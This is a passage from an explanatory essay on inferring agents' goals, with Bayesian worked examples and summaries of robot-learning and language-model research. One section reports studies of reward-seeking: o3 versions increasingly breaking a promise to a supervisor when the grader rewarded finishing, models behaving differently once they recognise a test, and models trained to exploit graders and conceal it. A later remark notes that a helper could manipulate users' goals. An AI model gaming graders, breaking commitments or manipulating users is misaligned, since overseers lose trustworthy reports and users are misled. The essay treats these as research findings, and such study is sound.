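But the method works only if the agent chooses optimally, or at least in a way the observer understands, so no choice of environments can separate the sensible explanation from the reversed one. The agent also has to want the same things in every environment and behave naturally during the test, but Ana may notice the tongs and pick them up to see what the robot will do. Letting the person teach doesn't remove the need for several situations. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that in the cooperative version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues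 studied, the person and the robot share a single task, so the ambiguity about rewards remains.

### When the observed agent is an AI system

Developers of AI systems face the same problem when they try to find out what their models are trying to do. They have some advantages over an observer of people, since they can copy a model, repeat an experiment hundreds of times, change what the model believes and look inside it.

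During training, an automatic grader usually scores a model's answers. A model that tries to do what its developers want and a model that tries to get a high score from the grader will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they try to measure it by making the two motives lead to different choices.

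They could have told the model in its instructions what the grader likes. But models often recognise such a statement as a test and choose what they think the tester wants to see. The researchers instead trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded some feature of the model's work and the company's leadership wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The measure is the difference between the copies:

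grader gap = (rate of the feature when the grader wants it) − (rate of the feature when the grader wants the opposite)

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows the leadership has a negative gap.

The documents have to give the two parties opposing preferences because a model's beliefs about what one party wants affect its beliefs about what the other wants. In early experiments, the researchers instilled only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A robot watching Ana could make the same mistake if it took her following a recipe as proof that she cares what the recipe's author thinks.

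Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but its task then turned out to require the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
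|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version might have looked honest in a test where it thought honesty earned a high score. On coding tasks, where the options differed only in harmless points of style, the average gap in the grader's favour also grew during training, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than others.

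The researchers checked the method on models whose motives they already knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, each to please a different party (users, the grader or the leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. Training the same model to cheat on tests raised its average gap on one coding feature from 33 to 86 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account, adds that the change was much smaller in Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly. This is good evidence that the gap reflects a real tendency, although the researchers can't rule out an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents.

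The gap still doesn't reveal a final goal. A model might want high scores for their own sake, or because a low score would lead its developers to change it. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure doesn't distinguish these two motives. A grader's approval, like money, is useful for almost any aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. To test whether investigators can uncover a model's hidden motives, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit flaws in its graders and to hide that it does so.

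Looking inside a model can provide evidence that its behaviour doesn't. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, as it moved through grids towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

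The behaviour is consistent with the model wanting keys a little, and also with it wanting only the goal but having a habit of heading for keys. This is a real example of the ambiguity between reward and planner. Arghal and colleagues suspect a habit, because keys usually mean progress in the games described in language models' training data.

They therefore trained small networks, called probes, to read the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The probes recovered a blurred map that got about 70% of the squares right and, on average, placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if this map had been accurate. Many of its errors may therefore have come from a false picture of the grid rather than from wanting something else, much as Ana might use the pot because she thinks the kettle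 is broken.

That figure is probably too generous. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so even an unrelated map would make some wrong moves look sensible. The model's moves also fitted the true grid slightly better than the map from the probes, at about 87% against 82.5%. And a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Altering the model's internal activity one layer at a time didn't change its moves. They changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text.

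Arghal and colleagues doubt that Amin and Singh's conditions hold for language models, which don't choose optimally and may not want the same things in every setting. Evidence from inside the model can partly make up for this, because two explanations that predict the same behaviour may describe different internal processes. But researchers still have to decide which processes count as wants and which as habits, which requires assumptions like the ones people make about each other.

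## When the true goal is not on the list

Ana has put the large pot on the stove and now starts putting empty jam jars in it. Hardly anyone would do this while making tea, pasta or soup, but those are the only goals the robot considers. Suppose it gives the action a likelihood of 0.0001 if she is making tea, the same for pasta, and 0.0002 for soup, because people sometimes store soup in jars.

| Candidate goal | Probability after the pot | Likelihood of the jars | Product | Posterior |
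|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.08 | 0.0001 | 0.000008 | 0.06 |
| Pasta | 0.61 | 0.0001 | 0.000061 | 0.47 |
| Soup | 0.31 | 0.0002 | 0.000061 | 0.47 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.00013 | 1.00 |

No goal on the robot's list explains why Ana touched the jars, yet this action raised its confidence that she is making a meal from 92% to 94%. Only the ratios between the likelihoods affect the posteriors, so the result would be the same if all three likelihoods were a million times smaller.

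Most methods assume that the true goal is on the list. *GRAIL* (2026), which learns how agents pursue each goal by imitating them, describes a closed, known list as the standard set-up and leaves unlisted goals to future work. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) addresses shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot and the robot helps. The robot selects goals that are plausible in the scene, and the method also assumes that the person's real goal is one of them.

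In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) moved a simulated robot arm along the best path to a place that wasn't one of the two goals on the robot's list. The movement was unlikely under both goals but less unlikely under one, and the probability of that goal quickly rose to 1. A robot that shared control according to this probability would have taken over completely and steered to the wrong place.

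### Why more evidence doesn't help

It would be natural to expect the robot to correct itself as it sees more. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens instead. Under certain conditions, belief settles on the candidates whose predictions come closest to the behaviour, however poor those predictions are. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

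D(g) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / P(a | g)]

Here p(a) is how often the agent takes action a, and P(a | g) is how often the observer expects it under goal g. The divergence is zero if the predictions are exactly right. It grows when the agent often takes actions that are unlikely under g.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains where this measure comes from, using an observer who considers only A and B when the truth is C. Each observation adds log P(a | A) − log P(a | B) to the logarithm of the odds of A over B. Over many observations, these additions average D(B) − D(A), so after n of them:

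log(odds of A over B) ≈ log(prior odds) + n × [D(B) − D(A)]

If A is even slightly closer than B, the last term eventually outweighs any prior and the probability of A approaches 1, no matter how bad A and B both are.

Suppose Ana sterilises a batch of jars every week in the same way, and the robot assumes that she has the same goal each time. The probability of a batch is 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006 if the goal is pasta and 0.45 × 0.0002 = 0.00009 if it is soup. Because every batch is the same, D is minus the logarithm of these numbers, which is 9.7 for pasta and 9.3 for soup. If sterilising were on the list, with likelihoods of 0.95 for the pot and 0.9 for the jars, its divergence would be only 0.16. Soup is a terrible explanation, but its divergence is 0.4 lower than pasta's, so each batch multiplies the odds of soup over pasta by 1.5. Pasta and soup are equally likely after the first batch.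 After eleven batches the robot is 98% sure of soup, and after twenty it is more than 99.9% sure.

*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a similar result for models with infinitely many unknowns, so a much bigger list doesn't solve the problem if the truth still isn't on it. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) contrasts this with having a bad prior. More data gradually reduce the prior's influence, but they generally can't repair a wrong model.

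If several candidates are equally close, the robot's belief may never settle. Suppose half of Ana's actions are twice as likely if her goal is pasta, the other half are twice as likely if it is soup, and they come in random order. A sensible observer would remain undecided, but the robot's odds double or halve at random with each action. After 100 actions, they will typically be about ten doublings away from where they started, or roughly 1,000 to 1, and chance determines which meal they favor. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) cites a proof that the odds between equally wrong models wander in this way.

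Biologists have met the same problem when using molecular sequences to infer how species are related. They had long noticed that Bayesian methods gave some family trees suspiciously high probabilities. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) attributes this to the method's tendency to support one model with high confidence and reject the others when all are nearly equally wrong. The robot's even split between pasta and soup is therefore unlikely to last, and it never meant that the robot doubted its list.

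Jewson reviews a common way to reduce this overconfidence, which is to raise the likelihood to a power w below 1:

P(g | a) ∝ P(g) × P(a | g)^w

If the robot uses a w of 0.5 for both the pot and the jars, the probability that Ana is making a meal falls from 94% to 79%. This is more cautious, but the other 21% goes to tea, which is also wrong.

A wrong guess about someone's goal can still be useful. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) accepts that the probabilities of implausible models can help with prediction, as long as nobody takes them too seriously. A robot that wrongly believes Ana is making soup will still correctly predict that the water will boil and that she will need the hob for a while. The mistake causes trouble when the robot acts on it, for example by adding stock cubes to the water.

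### Checking how surprising the behaviour was

The sum in Bayes' rule, which the robot has already calculated, could indicate that the true goal is missing from its list. This sum is the probability the robot would have given the action in advance, averaged over the goals on the list. It was 0.295 for the pot but is only 0.00013, or about 1 in 7,700, for the jars. The posteriors don't show this difference, so the robot has to check the sum separately.

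A low probability isn't enough to suggest that Ana's goal is missing from the list, because almost anything is improbable if described in enough detail. If the robot recorded that Ana put 510 grams of spaghetti in the pot at 12:04, the probability would be tiny under every goal, including pasta. The robot should instead compare the probability with what it would expect if its list were complete. It can simulate Ana's next action many times, using its beliefs about her goal, and count how often the result is at least as improbable as what she did. If this happens in fewer than one simulation in a thousand, the jars are a real surprise.

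The designer still has to decide how surprising an action must be before the robot reacts. If the robot watches a thousand actions a day and reacts to the most surprising 0.1%, it will raise about one false alarm a day even if its list of goals is complete. The check also doesn't show how likely it is that a goal is missing, because Ana could have put the jars in the pot by mistake.

### Adding "something else" to the list

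The designer can get such a probability by adding a fourth candidate, "something else", that stands for every unlisted goal. Suppose it has a prior of 0.02, and tea, pasta and soup share the other 0.98 in the same proportions as before. Nobody knows what Ana would do if she had an unlisted goal, so every action gets the same likelihood, 0.05, under "something else".

After the pot, the probability of "something else" falls to 0.3%, because pasta and soup predicted the pot much better. After the jars, it rises to 57%. Its likelihood of 0.05 is much lower than an ordinary action has under a good explanation, but much higher than a strange action has under a bad one, so its probability rises only when the other candidates explain the action poorly.

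The result depends heavily on the two numbers the designer chose.

| Prior | Likelihood of any action | Probability after the pot | Probability after the jars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.3% | 57% |
| 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.03% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.8% | 88% |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.4% | 95% |

The likelihood has more influence than the prior because the robot applies it again with every action. With a likelihood of 0.01, the robot would still be about 89% sure that Ana was making a meal.

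Researchers in other fields have the same difficulty. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) weighs evidence about whether digital systems are conscious using a list of theories. Its researchers considered reserving some probability for an unknown theory, but had no good way to decide how probable it was or what it would predict. They warn that their results reflect current theories, not every possibility. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) compares an optimist and a pessimist about a theory in particle physics who differ only in the prior they give to alternative explanations, including those nobody has thought of.

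The supersymmetry paper bases that prior on past experience in similar situations, and a robot could do the same. If Ana turned out to be doing something unlisted on two of the last hundred occasions, 0.02 is a reasonable starting value. This count will be too low if the robot learns about its mistakes only when she complains.

The likelihood is harder to choose, because it depends on how finely the robot describes actions. The likelihoods of all possible actions under a goal must add up to 1, so giving each one 0.05 assumes that Ana has twenty possible actions. If the robot distinguishes ten thousand, each gets only 0.0001. The jars are then no more likely under "something else" than under pasta, so they give the robot no reason to suspect an unlisted goal. Grouping actions into a few broad kinds avoids this problem, but the designer has to choose the groups.

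Ordinary actions also reduce the robot's suspicion that the true goal is not on its list. Suppose Ana next asks for the tongs, a request with a likelihood of 0.1 under pasta, as before. The probability of "something else" falls from 57% to 54%, although she wants the tongs for the jars. Even when "something else" is the most probable candidate, the robot still has to find out what the missing goal is.

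### Low β as a warning

The robot can also question its assumption about how reliably Ana pursues her goals. So far, it has kept β, the rationality parameter, at 1. If it infers β together with the goal, a missing goal will make Ana look careless:

P(g, β | a) ∝ P(a | g, β) × P(g, β)

Suppose the robot considers two values of β, with a 98% probability that β is 1 and a 2% probability that β is 0, where Ana acts at random. At β = 0, the pot has a likelihood of 0.5 under every goal, since she could have used the kettle instead. If there are twenty things she could do next, the jars have a likelihood of 0.05. The probability that β is 0 rises to 3% after the pot and 93% after the jars.

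The robot's other beliefs return almost to where they began, at 0.47 for tea, 0.31 for pasta and 0.22 for soup. The robot has in effect stopped learning from behaviour it can't explain. The arithmetic is nearly the same as for "something else", but here the robot attributes the mismatch to Ana's carelessness, when the actual cause is that her goal isn't on the list.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, applied this method to preferences. They call β the robot's situational confidence, meaning how well anything on its list can explain what a person does in the current situation. Their robot learns what people want it to do with a cup, and its model of how they choose a path x for the cup is:

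P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β θ·Φ(x))

Φ(x) measures three features of the path: how efficient it is, how far the cup is from the table, and how close it comes to a laptop. θ is a set of weights representing how much the person cares about each feature. The robot considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, all equally likely at first. It should raise a warning if, for every set of weights, the most probable β is below a chosen threshold. The researchers kept the sets of weights the same overall size so they could compare the values of β.

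Twelve people guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The researchers then calculated what the robot would have inferred in four cases.

| What people tried to do | On the robot's list? | Typical result from one demonstration | Result from all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Correct weights, high β | Correct weights, fairly high β |
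| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear weights, low β | No clear weights, lower β |
| The same, from another starting position | No | Low β, or high β for avoiding the laptop | Low β, with some preference for avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several possible sets of weights | Correct weights, fairly high β |

The first two cases went as the researchers had hoped. Ten of the twelve demonstrations with the laptop gave a clear, correct answer. The other two came too close to the laptop, which lowered β when the robot combined all twelve.

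In the third case, some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot confidently concluded from one of these paths that the person cared about the laptop. Only the people whose paths passed close to the laptop gave the robot reason to doubt that its list included the true goal.

The fourth case shows the opposite error. Closeness to the table was on the list, but most people's demonstrations looked like a series of mistakes because they lowered the cup gradually. According to the robot's model, the best path lowers the cup to the table immediately and keeps it there. The robot could identify the preference with confidence only when it combined all twelve demonstrations.

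### Learning less from what the robot can't explain

The joint calculation is too slow for a robot that has to react while someone is pushing it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, had already developed a faster approximation for that situation. Suppose a woman pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. Her push also happens to lower the cup, so an ordinary learning robot concludes that she wants the cup closer to the table. But if she had wanted that, she could have pushed straight down with less effort. The robot estimates β from the effort she would have wasted:

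β̂ = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is her push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, ‖u‖² measures effort, and k is the number of independent ways she can push. With seven joints, k is 7. If her push took 10 units of effort, β̂ is 3.5 when 9 would have been enough and 0.5 when 3 would have been enough.

The robot then uses β̂ to decide how much to learn:

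new weights = old weights − α × r × (features after the push − features before)

α sets the size of each learning step. The robot calculates r, the probability that the push was about something on its list, from β̂ and from the change in the features. If r is 1, this is the ordinary learning rule. If r is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push.

In a user study, twelve people pushed a robot arm to correct it when it either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. Each person worked with two versions of the robot, one that estimated β and one that always used the ordinary rule. The relevant feature was on the robot's list in two of the four tasks and missing in the other two.

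When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β came significantly closer to the behaviour people had asked for (p = 0.001). When the feature was on the list, the two versions did about equally well (p = 0.9991), so the extra caution did no measurable harm. Participants also reported significantly less unintended learning with the cautious robot (p = 0.0046), but they didn't feel that it understood them better or completed the task better. That makes sense, because the robot had avoided learning the wrong preference but still hadn't learned the right one.

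Zurek and colleagues used a similar estimate to decide how much control a robot should take from a person steering it with a keyboard. When they moved the arm to the unlisted place, β stayed low for both known goals, and the robot left the person in full control. In a study with eleven people and a simulated arm, they compared this robot with one that kept β at 1. When the goal was missing from the robot's list, participants made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys with the new robot, and did about as well as with no help. When the goal was on the list, the two robots helped about equally.

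These studies were small, and most participants had a technical background. They also tested arm movements with a few known features or goals, so the numbers may not hold for a whole kitchen.

### When the list can explain almost anything

A low β has several possible causes. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing preference from an error in the model of how people choose. Zurek and colleagues add that a very clumsy person pursuing a known goal may look like someone with a new goal. Checking the sum in Bayes' rule and adding "something else" to the list of goals have the same weakness, since both respond to any behaviour the robot predicted badly.

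The opposite failure is worse because it produces no warning. With a rich enough list, some candidate will fit almost any behaviour fairly well, even if the true goal is missing. The robot then attributes whatever remains unexplained to the person's slight carelessness. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) calls this the method's greatest drawback.

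For example, suppose the designer replaces the list of tea, pasta and soup with a reward function that can put any value on any object being in any place. The robot can now explain what Ana does with the jars perfectly by concluding that she likes having jars in hot water. β stays high and nothing seems wrong, but if the robot acted on this conclusion, it might put the jars back in the pot every time she took them out.

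Bobu and colleagues see more varied evidence as the only solution. If Ana likes jars in hot water, that explains why she puts them in, but not why she takes them out ten minutes later and fills them with jam. Each action may fit some reward function, but eventually no single function on the list will explain them all. This takes longer with a richer list, and nobody has worked out how much evidence is enough.

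A robot that considers only three goals will often lack the true one, but it has a good chance of noticing. The designer can make the true goal less likely to be missing by giving the robot a very flexible reward function, but then the robot may discover that it is missing too late to help.

### Deleting the true goal

Researchers can test whether an observer would notice that the true goal is missing by taking recorded behaviour with a known goal, deleting that goal from the list, and checking whether the observer becomes less confident or raises a warning. They also need to run the same recordings with the full list, because an observer that is always in doubt would pass the first part too.

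In *WoRD*, Anschel and Keren (2026) ran this test on four observers in a simulated world with two goals and an obstacle between them. In each of 200 runs, they removed the agent's true goal from the list of answers and left the other goal and two places well away from the agent's path, so every available answer was wrong. The table shows how confident each observer was in its top choice at the end of the run.

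| Observer | How it judges each goal | Average confidence | Runs in which it was at least 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Waypoint Recognizer | Reference paths from hand-written rules of motion | 1.00 | 100% |
| Simple rule | Distance and direction | 0.98 | 95% |
| Particle filter | Many simulated guesses about the agent's motion | 0.82 | 38% |
| WoRD | Paths generated by a network trained on recordings | 0.80 | 3% |

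WoRD, Anschel and Keren's own method, clearly did best, but the 3% figure overstates how well it did. It still gave a wrong goal a probability of 80% on average, so a robot that acted once a goal reached 75% would probably have helped with the wrong goal in many of these runs. WoRD can spread probability over several wrong goals, but it cannot indicate that all of them are wrong.

This form of the test doesn't work for some observers. Anschel and Keren had to exclude a neural network that classified paths directly, because its outputs were fixed to the goals in its training data. A language model is easier to test, since the researcher only has to leave the correct answer out of the prompt.

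Bobu and colleagues had run an early version of the test in 2018. Twelve people each pushed the arm to correct a particular feature, such as the cup's distance from the table. The researchers analysed the same pushes twice, once with that feature on the robot's list and once without it. The estimated β was significantly higher when the feature was on the list (p = 0.0017) and close to zero when it wasn't. However, the pushes the robot couldn't explain still changed its known features noticeably, so a robot that ignored β would have learned something false from them.

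The result also depends on which goal the tester deletes. Suppose the robot has "something else" on its list, with a prior of 0.02 and a likelihood of 0.05, and the tester deletes pasta. Ana, who is making pasta, puts the large pot on the stove and then adds spaghetti. Adding spaghetti has a likelihood of 0.02 under soup, because some people put it in soup, and 0.0001 under tea. The robot ends up giving soup a probability of 98% and "something else" 2%. The same robot suspected an unlisted goal when Ana put jars in the pot, because no listed goal resembled sterilising them. A tester should therefore delete each goal in turn, including those that closely resemble another goal on the list.

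## Adding goals the observer had not thought of

After Ana puts the jars in the pot, a robot whose list of possible goals includes "something else" has good reason to suspect that her goal is missing from the list, but it still doesn't know what to fetch. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) argues, Bayesian updating alone can't supply new goals, so they have to come from some other process.

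In the easiest case, a person supplies the new goals. *ODGR* (2024) defines a version of goal recognition in which new sets of goals arrive while the observer is working, and *GRAML* (2025) gives the example of a robot that finds a new recipe in the cookbook. GRAML trains a network to place action sequences close together if they serve the same goal and far apart if they don't. When a new recipe arrives, the system needs only one example of someone making it. It then compares the observed actions with an example of each goal and picks the closest. But nobody has told Ana's robot about sterilising jars, so it has to think of that goal itself.

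### How probable a new goal should be

If the robot does think of sterilising, it needs a prior for a goal it came up with only after seeing the evidence. One solution is to take this prior from the probability assigned to "something else". Below, the robot moves 0.001 of that 0.02 to sterilising and repeats the calculation from the beginning.

| Candidate goal | Prior | Likelihood of the pot | Likelihood of the jars | Posterior |
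|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| Pasta | 0.294 | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Soup | 0.196 | 0.45 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| Something else | 0.019 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sterilising jars | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.91 |

Pasta and soup are still equally likely after the robot thinks of sterilising. This is an example of what economists call "reverse" Bayesianism, the principle that becoming aware of a new possibility leaves the relative odds of the old ones unchanged (*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, 2024).

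An observer that invents goals after seeing the actions can also tailor them to the evidence. If the robot proposed that Ana's goal was to put a large pot on the stove and then put jars in it, both actions would have a likelihood of 1, and this goal would fit better than sterilising. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) compares such hypotheses to the epicycles that astronomers added to keep the earth at the centre of the universe. It proposes giving a new hypothesis the prior it would have had from the start, which is 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it. A goal that merely lists Ana's actions needs a longer program each time she does something, and each extra bit halves its prior. Nobody can calculate K exactly, so practical systems use rougher priors, such as how common a goal is.

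### Letting subgoals suggest goals

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, suggest that people get ideas about an agent's goal from the subgoals it has already reached. Someone who sees a friend boil a kettle thinks of tea, because boiling water and making tea often go together. This is fast because it takes no planning, but it can mislead.

In their main example, someone is stacking lettered blocks to spell a word and puts "i" on top of "n" and "k". An observer guesses "pink". The person then puts "t" on top of "p". Adding "p" to "ink" would still make "pink", so an observer that only completes fragments will keep guessing "pink". But someone who wanted to spell "pink" would be unlikely to cover the "p", which they needed next.

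Their method therefore combines quick suggestions with inverse planning. It extends SIPS, the earlier algorithm for agents that plan only a few steps ahead, and does the following after each action:

1. Propose N new goals that the current blocks suggest.
2. For each new goal, calculate how well it explains everything the agent has done so far. For each goal already on the list, count only the latest action.
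3. Draw N goals from the combined list in proportion to their weights, and merge any duplicates.

A goal that explains the actions badly gets a low weight in the second step and usually drops out in the third, as "pink" does after the "t". A new goal's weight is:

weight = P(goal, plans, actions) / Q(goal)

Here Q is the probability that the proposer would suggest this goal at this point. Dividing by Q keeps a goal from becoming more probable just because the proposer suggests it often. If the proposer suggests pasta ten times as often as jam, each suggestion of pasta gets a tenth of the weight of each suggestion of jam.

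Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method in a game called Block Words. They showed 100 people animations of blocks being stacked to spell a word, and asked them at several points to guess the word. It could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities. Each person saw eight of the 16 scenarios. People could list several guesses and withdraw them later. They earned ten cents for a correct answer, divided by the number of guesses on their list, which discouraged them from listing every possible word.

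The researchers compared people's guesses with those of three models. The exact model considered every possible word from the start, and the suggestion-only model completed fragments without inverse planning. They measured the overlap between two sets of guesses by dividing the probability the sets share by the total probability they cover. For example, if people are split evenly between "take" and "fake" and the model between "take" and "make", the overlap is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. The table gives results for both sampling models with N = 20.

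| Model | Overlap with people | Average probability of the true word | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.31 | 0.153 | 7.31 |
| Suggestions only | 0.32 | 0.147 | 0.001 |
| Suggestions and inverse planning | 0.34 | 0.173 | 0.44 |

The combined method's overlap with people was between 0.33 and 0.36 for all values of N. It was highest with only two samples, which suggests that people keep very few ideas in mind at once. The advantage over the exact model is small, and the researchers had tuned the models to match people's answers. But no model could be expected to get close to 1, because two groups of people overlapped by only 0.44.

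The clearest evidence that people use inverse planning comes from scenarios like the "pink" example, where the suggestion-only model was considerably less accurate than people. In one of them, the agent put "m" on top of "f". "Take" should then be more likely than "make" or "fake", and people and both models that plan drew that conclusion.

A method that considers a handful of words can be more accurate than the exact model, which considers them all, because the exact model gives the best possible answer only if its assumptions about the agent are correct. The suggested words also tend to complete a visible stack, as the true word did in many of the scenarios.

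The exact model could run only because the researchers had a dictionary, which let them write down the long list of possible goals in Block Words in advance. No such list exists for the goals a person might have in a kitchen.

### Goals in plain language

A language model can suggest goals without a dictionary. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had a language model propose possible mental states and estimate likelihoods, then calculated the posterior separately. This worked better than using the language model alone, even when the model was small. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to both suggest and weight descriptions of what someone is thinking, in steps much like those in Block Words.

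The method GOOD (short for "goals from open-ended dialogue") adds new goals during a conversation. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, in which the list of goals starts with a single entry called "Unspecified". To get a likelihood for each goal, the program tells a language model to role-play someone who has that goal, then measures the probability the model assigns to the user's actual words. For "Unspecified", the model role-plays a person with no stated goal.

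Suppose the list contains cocoa and noodles, and the user says "I'd like something refreshing". People who want cocoa or noodles are unlikely to say this, so "Unspecified" becomes the most likely option, and the program prompts the language model for new goals. The program also removes goals that the model classifies as irrelevant or unsafe, or that have been the least likely for several rounds.

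"Unspecified" plays the same role as "something else" on the robot's list, but its likelihood is less arbitrary because the language model estimates it separately for each remark, based on how often people say such things in general. This step requires a model whose users can see the probabilities of words it didn't generate, so the researchers used Llama 3.

Ma and colleagues tested this version with simulated users in an online grocery shop and a simulated house. Human raters judged whether the final basket, or the robot's actions, suited the user. GOOD did better than a version that kept a list of goals but didn't calculate likelihoods. It did not do significantly better than a version with no list, which read the whole conversation before acting.

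### Assistance games with changing goals

The later version gives a formal account of what such a helper should do. It builds on assistance games, in which a helper and a person share a reward that depends on the person's goal, but only the person knows the goal. The paperclip and staple problem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is an example. In the standard form, the person has a single, fixed goal from a set the designer specified.

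Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, replace that goal with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during the conversation. They call the result an open-universe assistance game. In their example, a user starts with "buy cake ingredients", then settles on "vanilla cake for 12" and adds "no dairy". The helper's reward is the number of current goals it has satisfied, and satisfied goals then leave the set.

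This fits real conversations better, since people often work out what they want as they talk. But if the reward counts satisfied goals and the helper can influence which goals the user has, it could earn more reward by talking the user into wanting lots of things that are easy to buy. A standard assistance game avoids this problem because the user's goal is fixed.

Nobody can solve such a game exactly, because there is no limit to the goals a person can put into words. GOOD approximates a solution with a language model that suggests sets of goals, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest. To rank them, it repeatedly asks the model which of two sets better represents what the user wants. A win adds two points to a set's wins (α) and a defeat adds two to its losses (β, unrelated to the rationality parameter). If both sets are equally likely, each gets one point for a win, and if both are equally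 unlikely, each gets one for a loss. Both totals start at 1, and the set's score is:

score = α / (α + β)

By default, the helper acts on a set only if its score is at least 0.85 and has low enough variance. Three wins without a defeat are enough, since they give a score of 7/8, or 0.875. A set with one defeat needs eight wins.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately, using 30 multiple-choice questions with five options each. When the candidates included four rewordings of every option, so that some were always correct, the pairwise method ranked a correct one first every time. Asking the model directly for the most likely candidate worked only about 60% of the time. When a model instead generated ten candidates from the question, with no guarantee that any was correct, the pairwise method's accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as every other method's, since ranking can't find a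 correct answer that isn't among the candidates.

*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025) found a similar gap in a more realistic task, in which models used video, sound and digital records to infer what the wearer of a device wanted. Large models picked the right goal from a list 83% of the time, compared with 93% for people. When models had to come up with goals themselves, the best ones suggested a relevant goal only 55% of the time. Newer models may do better at both.

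In full conversations, people's ratings favoured the later version of GOOD more clearly than the earlier one. The table shows average ratings as percentages of the maximum. "Simple ranking" means asking the language model for the most likely set instead of comparing pairs.

| What people rated | No goal list | GOOD, simple ranking | GOOD, pairwise ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping basket | 65 | 77 | 75 |
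| Household robot's actions | 44 | 62 | 63 |
| Conversation about shopping | 69 | 72 | 76 |
| Conversation with the robot | 67 | 89 | 87 |

Keeping a list seems to help, while the way of ranking it hardly matters. This small study used GPT-4.1-mini to run the helpers and another language model to play the users. The main tests used newer models, added programming tasks, and had a language model do the scoring. At least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat the helpers without a list in every area. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because GOOD had several configurations and each rival had only one.

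### Using actions and words without a list

GOOD learns what people want from what they say. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) also uses people's actions. Its method, BALI, is for a robot that takes turns with a person on a shared task. The person begins with a vague preference, such as "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast", and then starts cooking.

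After each action, a language model condenses everything so far into one sentence, suggests goals that fit, and scores them. The robot then considers what it could do next. A language model estimates how strongly each goal and each stated preference calls for each action, and the robot adds up these estimates:

score(action) = Σ (weight of goal × relevance to goal) + Σ (weight of preference × relevance to preference)

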